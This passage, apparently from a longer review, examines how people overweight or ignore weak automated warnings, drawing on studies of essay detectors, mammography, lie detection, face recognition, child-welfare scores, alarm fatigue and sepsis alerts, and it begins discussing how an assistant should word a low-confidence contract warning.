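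No teacher saw a middling score, which seriously limits what we can learn from the experiment about weak warnings. A score of 40% might have lowered the student's marks half as much as a score of 87%, or hardly at all. Every teacher also saw a report, so we can't separate how far the 87% score lowered marks from how far the 7% score raised them.

### Looking for confirmation

When the detection score was low, the red highlighting lowered the mark by only 1.4 points, which could be chance, though it did lower the rating for language. When the score was high, highlighting the same four sentences lowered the mark by another 9 points, but it raised the rated likelihood of AI authorship only slightly, from 5.93 to 6.35, perhaps because that rating was already so high.

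Du and colleagues suggest that the high score made teachers suspicious, and that they then saw ordinary stock phrases as signs of machine writing when these were highlighted. This would be confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and interpret information in ways that support what one already suspects. The experiment did not track what teachers looked at or thought as they read, so this explanation is an inference from their marks. Teachers may instead have treated the highlighting as additional evidence, which would also be a mistake if they gave it full weight, because it came from the same detector as the score.

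Someone who gives a flag the right weight can still go badly wrong if they then look only for confirmation. Suppose a teacher sees a flag and rightly concludes that there is a 20% chance that AI wrote an essay. They then look for stock phrases and find four. If each phrase appears in 90% of AI-written essays and 80% of students' own, and the phrases are independent of one another, each has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. Together they should raise the probability to 29%. But a teacher who asks only whether AI would write each phrase will answer yes four times. If they treat each phrase as twice as common in AI-written essays as in students' own, they will arrive at 80%.

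What people already believe can also affect which flags they accept. A study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, described in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), found no general tendency to follow an algorithm, but participants were more likely to follow its negative advice when the person concerned belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In the 2024 paper's own experiment, 260 people reviewed an algorithm's scores for job applicants. About 60% of those who saw biased scores did not notice the bias, even when asked about it directly. But participants who saw biased scores still changed them more often than those who saw unbiased ones, so people can correct some of an algorithm's errors without recognising the pattern behind them.

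Directing attention is also one of the main benefits of a flag. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category (the standard grade for findings in breast images), their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had missed, trusting the AI more than their own first judgment, and unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. A flag may give someone new evidence of their own if it sends them back to the image, but not if it only makes them more confident.

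### When a flag replaces the search

The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, quoted by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, define automation bias as using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a false flag, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

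People can examine a case less carefully without having blind faith in machines. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from overreliance, a behaviour. Someone with little time may accept a language model's answer without checking it, even without much confidence in it. The fact-checkers' slight loss of effort, described earlier, is a mild example.

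A much-cited experiment on radiologists produced far larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
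|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The number of radiologists in each group comes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal. The 45.5% figure is rough because it is based on only five very experienced readers.

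The experiment tested wrong advice from a system that radiologists had just come to trust, not their response to flags they knew were weak or doubtful. It also had no condition without AI, so it can't show how much of the fall in accuracy was due to the wrong suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the images correctly on their own, for example, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40.

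A person can follow a wrong suggestion without giving the AI too much weight. In the second set, 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct, so a radiologist who copied every one would have scored 70%. If the rates in the table hold for that set, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% and the very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists would have done better to copy the AI every time, even though this would have made them wrong in all 12 of the cases that showed the bias. The very experienced radiologists did slightly better than copying because they had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, which the others mostly lacked.

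In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings by three people, but this is more direct evidence that a false flag changes what inexperienced people think they see.

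Errors of omission can be just as large. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers typically found 71% on their own but only 39% with the AI. Their eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. The results suggest that when a system marks suspicious places, people take an unmarked place as a sign that nothing is there. The test contained far more AI errors than normal screening would, so the figures do not show how many cancers readers miss in practice.

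Newer trials have tested advice from language models. Sánchez describes one with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a model whenever they liked. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The training did not prevent the harm, but the trial can't show whether training reduced it because there was no untrained group.

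Physicians may also use too little of a model's advice. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Both trials' results would fit if physicians find it hard to tell good advice from bad and so accept some of each.

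Human advice probably causes the same problem. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Newer studies do not always measure automation bias well. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This measure also includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

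### Accusing someone with a machine's support

Following a flag that deserves little weight can be safer for a reviewer if wrongly overruling a flag attracts more blame than wrongly following one. A reviewer who overrules a correct warning may have to explain why they ignored it, while one who follows a false warning can cite the warning as the reason for checking.

In the earlier checking example, a check was worthwhile when the probability of a problem was above 5%. Suppose that blame makes it three times as bad for the reviewer to miss a problem that the system had flagged. The reviewer will then check any flagged case above 1.7%. If they start at 2% and see flag B, the weak flag with a likelihood ratio of 1.22, they will raise their estimate to 2.4% and check the case, although 2.4% is still below 5%. The flag changes their decision when it should not, even though they have given it the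 right weight as evidence.

There is little direct evidence that AI leads doctors to do more defensive testing. Sánchez points out that doctors may be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one, but calls the effect on testing an untested hypothesis.

The closest experiment concerns accusations of lying. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, trained a language model on 1,536 true and false statements about people's weekend plans. They then asked each of 2,040 people to judge one statement. A correct judgment earned the judge 50p, and an accusation put the bonus of the statement's writer at risk. Judges knew that half the statements were lies.

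The detector flagged 81% of the lies as false, but also 47% of the true statements. Its "lie" verdict therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and was right 63% of the time, which makes it a weak flag in the sense used here. Without the detector, judges accused 19% of writers of lying. When everyone saw its verdict, judges accused 40% of the writers it flagged. When judges could buy the verdict for 5p, about a third did, and those judges accused 85% of the writers it flagged.

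Seeing the verdict made the buyers accuse writers, and they do not seem to have been unusually suspicious to begin with. In another group, the researchers withheld the verdict from judges who asked to buy it. These judges accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% among those who had not asked, and the difference could be due to chance.

Accusations, like checks, depend on their consequences as well as on beliefs, so the 85% figure does not by itself show massive overweighting. After a "lie" verdict, accusing had an expected gain of about 13p over staying silent. A judge who cared only about the bonus should therefore have accused every time, while one willing to give up more than 13p to avoid harming the writer should never have accused.

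The effect on the writers can be calculated from the accusation rates and the share of accusations that were correct.

| Judges' access to the detector | Liars accused | Truthful writers accused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 23% |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 37% | 24% |
| Judges could buy the verdict | 33% | 31% |

When everyone saw the verdict, judges caught more than twice as many liars, and the number of truthful writers they accused barely rose. A weak flag can be useful to people who would otherwise be guessing. The difference in false accusations between the last two rows could be due to chance. However, if everyone behaved like those who bought the verdict, judges would accuse about 70% of liars and 43% of truthful writers.

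von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a detector may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto a machine. Their data give this only weak support. Judges who said they would feel guilty about a false accusation were no more or less likely to ask for the verdict. Judges were more likely to ask if they thought the detector was better than the average person, or better than they were. Some buyers may also have followed the verdict because they had paid for it.

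### Face-recognition matches used as more than leads

Police departments use face-recognition software to compare an image of a suspect with a database of photographs. The software lists people who look similar, but the culprit may not be in the database. Some departments therefore treat a match only as a lead, which is a reason to investigate someone but not proof of who they are.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) investigated what police did with such matches. According to a summary in Fortune (2025), 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by the software without any other evidence against them. In most cases, the police had not gathered basic information such as alibis and had ignored evidence that contradicted the match, including DNA in some cases.

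A man arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 is suing the detective in a federal court in Kentucky. His complaint says that the department's own policy allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the suit in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, but the ruling shows that people can also be blamed for following a machine.

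Even officers who look for more evidence can count the match twice. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, explains that the software picks out innocent people who resemble the suspect, which can mislead a witness who later sees their photograph. As an invented example, suppose a match leaves a 20% chance that the person is the culprit, and a witness then picks them out of a set of photographs. If witnesses choose the real culprit 60% of the time and a typical innocent person 6% of the time, the likelihood ratio seems to be 10, and the probability rises to 71%. But this person is in the set because they resemble the suspect. If witnesses choose an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5 and the correct probability is 27%, so the witness's choice adds little to the match.

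These arrests show that calling a match a lead does not guarantee that police will treat it as one. They can't show how often police give matches too much weight, because the public is more likely to hear about wrongful arrests, which can lead to lawsuits, than about cases where an officer checked a match, found an alibi and moved on.

### Child-welfare workers who overrode the score

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is in the top bands, the system labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. This requirement makes it harder for workers to disagree with the flag.

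A technical fault, discovered later, had distorted some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with those the system should have shown, to test whether workers followed the wrong ones. The data cover 11,802 reports on which workers had a real choice.

The tool changed which cases workers investigated, but not the overall share, which stayed at about 45%. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. However, workers did not follow the label automatically. They investigated only 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those given the label by mistake.

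Workers were especially good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. Of the families they visited in that range, investigators later opened a case or provided services for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others. So the workers had found real signs of need that the displayed score missed.

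They were less good at noticing when a score was too high. Outside the top band, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. In the top band, they still investigated more than half of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory. The evidence that people avoid errors of omission is therefore stronger than the evidence that they avoid errors of commission, the kind that false flags cause. However, a "mistaken" score here is one that differed from the model's intended output, often only slightly, so a family whose score was too high may still have needed a visit.

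De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers did so well. They heard about the allegation, which the score did not include, and could look up the original records that the fault had distorted. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A police officer with a face-recognition match may have no such knowledge to start from, since the match is often what made the person a suspect. What people know apart from the flag may therefore matter more than its label, since workers in Allegheny County overrode flags labelled "mandatory", while the officers in the Post's cases relied on matches that were supposed to be only leads.

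A randomised trial in another American county also found no sign of automatic deference. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 reports about children. For a randomly chosen subset, the teams deciding whom to investigate could consult a similar risk score, and they did so in at least 73% of these decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although these teams did not investigate more families overall or more families with high scores.

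The teams' notes suggest an explanation. When the score was available, their discussions focused more on things the algorithm did not capture, such as family structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved workers from piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to consider the new allegation. The gains were greatest in complex cases, including those where workers had said they were unsure. The workers made these decisions in groups of about five, so a person working alone might not use the spare time in the same way.

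## When do people ignore weak warnings instead?

After many false alarms, people respond to later alarms more slowly or less often. Psychologists call this the "cry-wolf effect", after Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy. It is the opposite of following a machine too readily. Unlike in most of the experiments described so far, participants in the experiments that show this effect go through a long series of alarms and learn how often they are true.

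Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means not acting as long as there is no alarm. An airport screener who opens every bag the scanner marks is complying with it, and one who waves through every unmarked bag is relying on it. In principle, compliance should depend on the alarm's PPV, and reliance on its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged cases that are clean. The cry-wolf effect is a fall in compliance, whereas the breast-screening readers who missed cancers that the AI had not marked relied on it too much.

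### Matching the share of true alarms

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, gave people a continuous tracking task and interrupted it with warnings. Participants earned bonuses for tracking accurately and for responding quickly to the warnings. They responded quickly at high PPVs and mostly slowly at low ones. In between, their response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one. According to a review of earlier work by Manzey and colleagues, quick responses predominated at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and slow ones at 0.25, the lowest value tested. Getty and colleagues found that people's strategies, including the slow responses, were close to the best possible for the bonuses and penalties on offer.

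Other participants have chosen less well. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students worked on two tasks while alarms went off that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates modestly.

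Matching lowers accuracy when people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose the PPV is 0.25 and someone responds to a random quarter of the alarms. They respond to a quarter of the true alarms and ignore three-quarters of the false ones, so they are right in 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 of cases, or 62.5%. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time.

Matching is still not the best strategy when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose missing a fault carries 10 penalty points and a needless response carries 1. Over 100 such alarms, responding to all of them totals 75 points, ignoring all of them totals 250, and matching totals about 206. The total changes linearly with the response rate, so the best rate is always 0% or 100%, unless those two rates give the same total.

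A student who matches may correctly believe that each alarm has a 25% chance of being true, and make a mistake only in how they act on that belief.

### A simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of PPVs in four experiments with 256 participants in all. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, solving arithmetic problems to order supplies while containers of the finished product went through a quality check. The alarm went off for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. That ratio stayed the same while the share of faulty containers ranged from 5% to 81%, giving PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Participants gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

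In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of 100 containers, they responded to about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 0.1 and to almost all of them when it was 0.7 or 0.9. At 0.3 and 0.5, the average response rates were close to the PPV, as if every participant were matching their response rate to it.

Individual results were more varied. Of the 35 people whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 3 responded to nearly all of them, and 16 responded to some and ignored others. This last group mostly responded more often than matching would require. The table shows the average response rates for this group and for the people who used a mixed strategy at a PPV of 0.7, and the share of correct decisions that follows from each rate.

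| PPV | Correct if the response rate equals the PPV | Actual response rate of people with a mixed strategy | Correct at that rate | Correct with the better all-or-none strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 20% | 74% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 47% | 51% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 66% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 84% | 64% | 70% |

At a PPV of 0.3, these people did about as well as if they had tossed a coin for each alarm. Under the experiment's scoring, they responded to weak alarms too much. Manzey and colleagues suggest that they were reluctant to ignore an alarm. The people who ignored nearly every alarm made the rational choice under that scoring, but doing so would be dangerous in a real plant, where a missed fault usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

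In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open the raw data behind an alarm. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do arithmetic, but it always showed whether the container was faulty. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, and nobody at the two lowest PPVs ignored 90% of alarms. As a result, people responded correctly to 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, compared with 82% at 0.7, where they more often acted without checking.

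Manzey and colleagues call the constant checking at low PPVs "over-checking" because it took time from the arithmetic, but judging by the points, most of it seems to have been worthwhile. At PPVs of 0.5 or less, participants completed about 14 fewer orders per block than those in the first experiment, which lost them 21 points. Checking every alarm instead of ignoring them all would have caught about 4 faulty containers per block at a PPV of 0.1, 14 at 0.3 and 26 at 0.5. Each catch was worth 4 points, because participants gained two points instead of losing two, so the gains were about 16, 58 and 106 points. Checking every alarm probably lost points only at a PPV of 0.1, and the loss was small.

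People were also less willing to risk ignoring a true alarm than following a false one. At a PPV of 0.9, most participants accepted a 10% chance of being wrong and acted on many alarms without checking. At a PPV of 0.1, ignoring an alarm carried the same 10% chance of being wrong, but they checked instead. The penalties for the two errors were equal, so they don't explain this caution. It may have come from the story about a chemical plant, or from a general feeling that following a false alarm is more forgivable than ignoring a true one.

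The other two experiments, with 60 people each, made checking harder. When a check took about 14 seconds, people checked slightly less often, but the pattern was the same, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding a third task had a larger effect, making people more likely to ignore poor alarms and to follow fairly good ones without checking. Participants again ignored most alarms at a PPV of 0.1, and at 0.7 they mostly acted on alarms without checking them.

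These comparisons are between separate, though nearly identical, experiments. The checks were also unusually good, whereas an auditor who opens a flagged file may still be unsure afterwards. Nobody knows how much uncertainty a check must remove before people find it worth making.

### Alarms that people should ignore but don't

People sometimes keep responding to a worthless warning even after practice with it. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* provides rare direct evidence of this. In its experiment, some participants received warnings that carried no valid information. Participants partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end. These were especially hard to ignore when the display merged the warning with the information that people were trying to judge.

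Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite similar findings that people may keep depending on automated aids in general after reliability falls below about 75%, even though they would do better without them. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching for other aircraft. When the alerts produced more false alarms and fewer misses, the pilots complied less and their tracking improved. This cry-wolf effect can therefore be part of dividing attention sensibly.

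False alarms may also make people trust a system less when it gives no warning. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each one. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how far people followed the red ones. But when the PPV of the red cues was 0.75 instead of 0.95, people stopped relying on the green cues, which were right 90% of the time in both conditions. Manzey's team found no such effect, so it is unclear how common it is. Where it occurs, a system that gives many doubtful flags will also lose the benefit of its all-clear signals.

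The same students gave good cues too little weight. With every version of the system, they would have distinguished the images better by following the cues alone. They learned after each image whether they had been right, so feedback does not guarantee that people will rely enough on a good aid.

### Air traffic controllers

Controllers who guide aircraft between airports get an automatic alert when two planes seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined flight data around 495 such alerts. About 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58% at different centres. Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that responses were slower, either of which would have suggested a cry-wolf effect.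 Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

These controllers could see the aircraft on a screen and judge for themselves whether two paths would cross, so they didn't have to decide from the alert alone. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied on the system more but complied with it less. More than half of the alerts were true, so this is a weak test of how people respond to alerts that are right less often.

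*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reviewed 315 alerts from West African airspace over 11 months and found that 313 (99.4%) were false, mostly because the system had plotted a single aircraft twice. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said they still analysed each alert before acknowledging it, while 27% said they inhibited these alerts because there were so many. This is a cry-wolf effect in a minority, though people's reports can differ from their behaviour. No accident or near miss followed from a missed alert, and the controllers had other, more accurate warnings of possible conflicts.

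Counting unanswered alerts can exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of these were very brief. If an alert ends before a controller can act on it, the lack of response is not evidence of distrust.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have the best-known problem with ignored warnings. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient safety primer, describes how busy clinicians become desensitised to alerts and stop responding to them properly. In one month, monitors on 66 intensive-care beds at an academic hospital produced more than two million alerts, or 187 per patient per day. Most hospital alerts are inconsequential, but clinicians also override critical ones. A teenager received 38 times the correct dose of an antibiotic, in large part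 because colleagues had advised the prescribing doctor to "just ignore the alerts". A 2011 Boston Globe investigation attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to failures to heed patient monitors.

Clinicians override drug alerts at very high rates. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, Fahrni and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier review that found override rates of 49% to 96%, and a study in Taiwan in which clinicians overrode 91.5% of about 11,000 drug interaction warnings. A more recent paper, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describes override rates that can exceed 90% and warns that overriding can become a habit.

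A high override rate doesn't prove neglect, because many of these alerts should be overridden. Carli's team found that the PPV of drug alerts, meaning the share that are clinically relevant, was mostly between 20% and 40%. If the PPV is 30%, a perfect clinician would override 70% of alerts. A clinician who overrides 90% must be overriding at least 20 of every 30 relevant ones, which is serious neglect. But if the PPV is only 10%, a clinician who overrides 90% could be right every time. Studies that report only the override rate can't distinguish these cases. Ray and Wilson (2026), in a review of systematic reviews, note that the criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present are poorly defined.

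Clinicians seem to respond very differently to different kinds of alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialty hospital that used three levels of alert. Alerts labelled as reminders stopped 0.99% of the 52,146 prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54.2% and mandatory alerts 96.9%. These figures do not isolate the effect of the label, because the hospital used the higher levels for different kinds of prescribing problem.

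Some overrides also look like judgment rather than fatigue. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of them, or 37%, a low rate for drug alerts. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had already used a painkiller of this type but only 4% of the others, a larger difference than people who had stopped reading the alerts would have produced. A clinician may reasonably think that a patient who has taken such a drug without trouble can take it again, though that may not have been medically right in every case.

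A fairly informative AI can still produce mostly false alerts, as happens with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of a widely used model from Epic, a supplier of electronic medical records. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the 31,951 hospital stays they studied. The model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5 but a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

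Those figures count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and clinicians see alerts one at a time. When the researchers judged individual predictions by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the PPV fell to 4%, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The model ran without showing its alerts to doctors, so the researchers could not measure how doctors would have responded.

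Many hospitals let staff mute such alerts for a while, so a false alert can cause staff to miss a later correct one, as in the cry-wolf effect. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one. The model's score for ranking risky moments above safe ones fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They think this happened because early false alerts silenced later ones for patients who did develop sepsis.

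Doctors may also ignore an alert because it comes too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the first version of the model in two emergency departments, where its PPV was 7.6%. In half of the 2,253 cases with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. If the doctor has already recognised the illness, the alert adds nothing. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found that many trainee doctors consider sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

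### How fast people learn an AI's accuracy

People may overrate a poor warning system or dismiss it, depending partly on what they expected and how fast experience changes their minds. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured this with 240 people and 7,200 trials. Participants used what looked like one AI assistant for three tasks of ten trials each. It was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on trip planning and 90% on questions about pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance the AI would be right next time.

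The researchers compared these estimates with a simple form of Bayes' rule:

change in estimate = (outcome − estimate so far) ÷ (n + t)

Here the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen in the task, and n is the number of past answers the person's starting belief counts as. Someone who starts at 70% with an n of 6 should drop 10 points, to 60%, if the AI's first answer is wrong. On average, participants moved in the right direction by about half the correct amount, which would leave this person at 65%.

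That benchmark depends on participants' own predictions. To find n, Biswas and colleagues asked them before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Participants therefore changed their beliefs about half as much as their predictions implied. If they exaggerated how much a single answer would sway them, the true shortfall is smaller. Still, the estimate stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 when the researchers treated inconsistent predictions in different ways.

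People's beliefs about the AI also carried over from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues count any carryover as a departure from rationality. Some of it seems defensible, since a system that is good at one task may well be good at another. But in this study, the task where the AI was most helpful was a poor guide to the next one, because the AI answered nine out of ten picture questions correctly and then got seven out of ten grammar questions wrong.

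The experiment concerned answers, so applying it to warning flags is an extrapolation. Suppose a reviewer expects 70% of flags to be true and gives that expectation the weight of six observed flags (n = 6), but only two of the first ten flags are true. A Bayesian would then expect 39% of flags to be true, while someone who adjusts half as much would still expect 54%. That reviewer would keep overrating the flags, though slow learning would also delay a disappointed reviewer in noticing that a system had improved. Longer experience may solve the problem. Manzey's participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and most could then estimate the alarm's hits and false alarms quite accurately.

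Outside the laboratory, what people learn about warnings also depends on whether they check them. A reviewer who opens every flagged file finds out which flags were true, but one who has stopped opening them gets no more feedback and so can't discover that the flags are now worth reading. Neglect could therefore last longer than overweighting, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Conditions that favour each error

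The table sets out which conditions push people each way. Only some of the links come from experiments that varied the condition in question.

| Condition | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People know from experience or instructions that the PPV is low | More ignored or delayed responses | Direct tests in several alarm experiments |
| Checking is quick and conclusive | Much less ignoring | Comparison of two nearly identical experiments |
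| People are very busy | More ignoring at very low PPVs, more unchecked compliance at high ones | Comparison of two nearly identical experiments |
| People can see the problem for themselves | Fewer harmful non-responses | Inference from air traffic records |
| People have met only a few flags and get no feedback | Overweighting of poor flags | Inference from differences between studies |
| Nobody has stated how reliable the flags are | Overweighting if people expect too much, neglect if they expect too little | Inference from how slowly beliefs change |
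| The same AI has done well at another task | Too much initial trust in its flags | Direct test for answers, inference for flags |

The inference about feedback comes from comparing different studies. The teachers who marked down an essay after seeing a high AI-detection score had seen one report from an unfamiliar detector, and the people judging ages got no feedback on individual photographs. The alarm participants had both practice and the true figures. But these studies also differed in their tasks, stakes and measures. Stating a system's reliability also does not fully solve the problem, since people who knew that a lie detector was right only 54% of the time still gave its verdicts too much weight.

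Experience may also teach people to ignore the wrong warnings. People in the alarm experiments responded to the PPV, which does not measure the strength of the evidence. If reviewers behave like the participants who could not check, they will learn to ignore many warnings from flag A, which gives strong evidence of a rare problem, and to follow most warnings from flag B, which gives weak evidence of a problem that has an even chance of being present. Given the costs in the earlier checking example, ignoring flag A would be the more serious mistake.

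## How should an assistant word and display a low-confidence warning?

Suppose an AI assistant reviews a supply contract and displays this message:

> Warning: this agreement contains potential issues that may expose you to significant legal and financial risk. Please review it carefully before signing.

The assistant raised the warning because clause 8 gives the customer 30 days to pay, while Schedule 2 gives 45. Such differences are often deliberate, because a schedule may cover different goods. In this invented example, the assistant has produced 200 notes about mismatched payment periods, and 30 of them led to a correction, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 15%. A lawyer can usually settle the question in two minutes. The message contains none of these facts. Researchers have tested some of the choices in rewriting it, and the others are based on reasoning.

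### Is the warning worth showing?

Suppose a missed conflict takes 40 minutes to sort out later. Checking 20 of these notes takes 40 minutes and finds about three errors, which saves 120 minutes, so the assistant should show them. If only one note in 200 were right, finding each error would take nearly seven hours, and the assistant should leave such notes out. Checking breaks even at a PPV of 5%, the same action threshold as in the earlier example.

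Careful wording cannot make a warning useful if the warning carries no information. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. The researchers chose questions on which its answers were right half the time. One group saw the answers stated plainly. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The table gives estimates from the paper's statistical models, so the columns do not average exactly.

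| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges prevented most of the harm that the plain answers caused. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw these hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI, so it was best not to show a signal this poor.

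### Words, percentages and counts

In a review of earlier research, Kim and colleagues note that people often prefer words to numbers and find them more intuitive. Even experts misread numbers. But words are imprecise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a language model's answer depending on its opening phrase.

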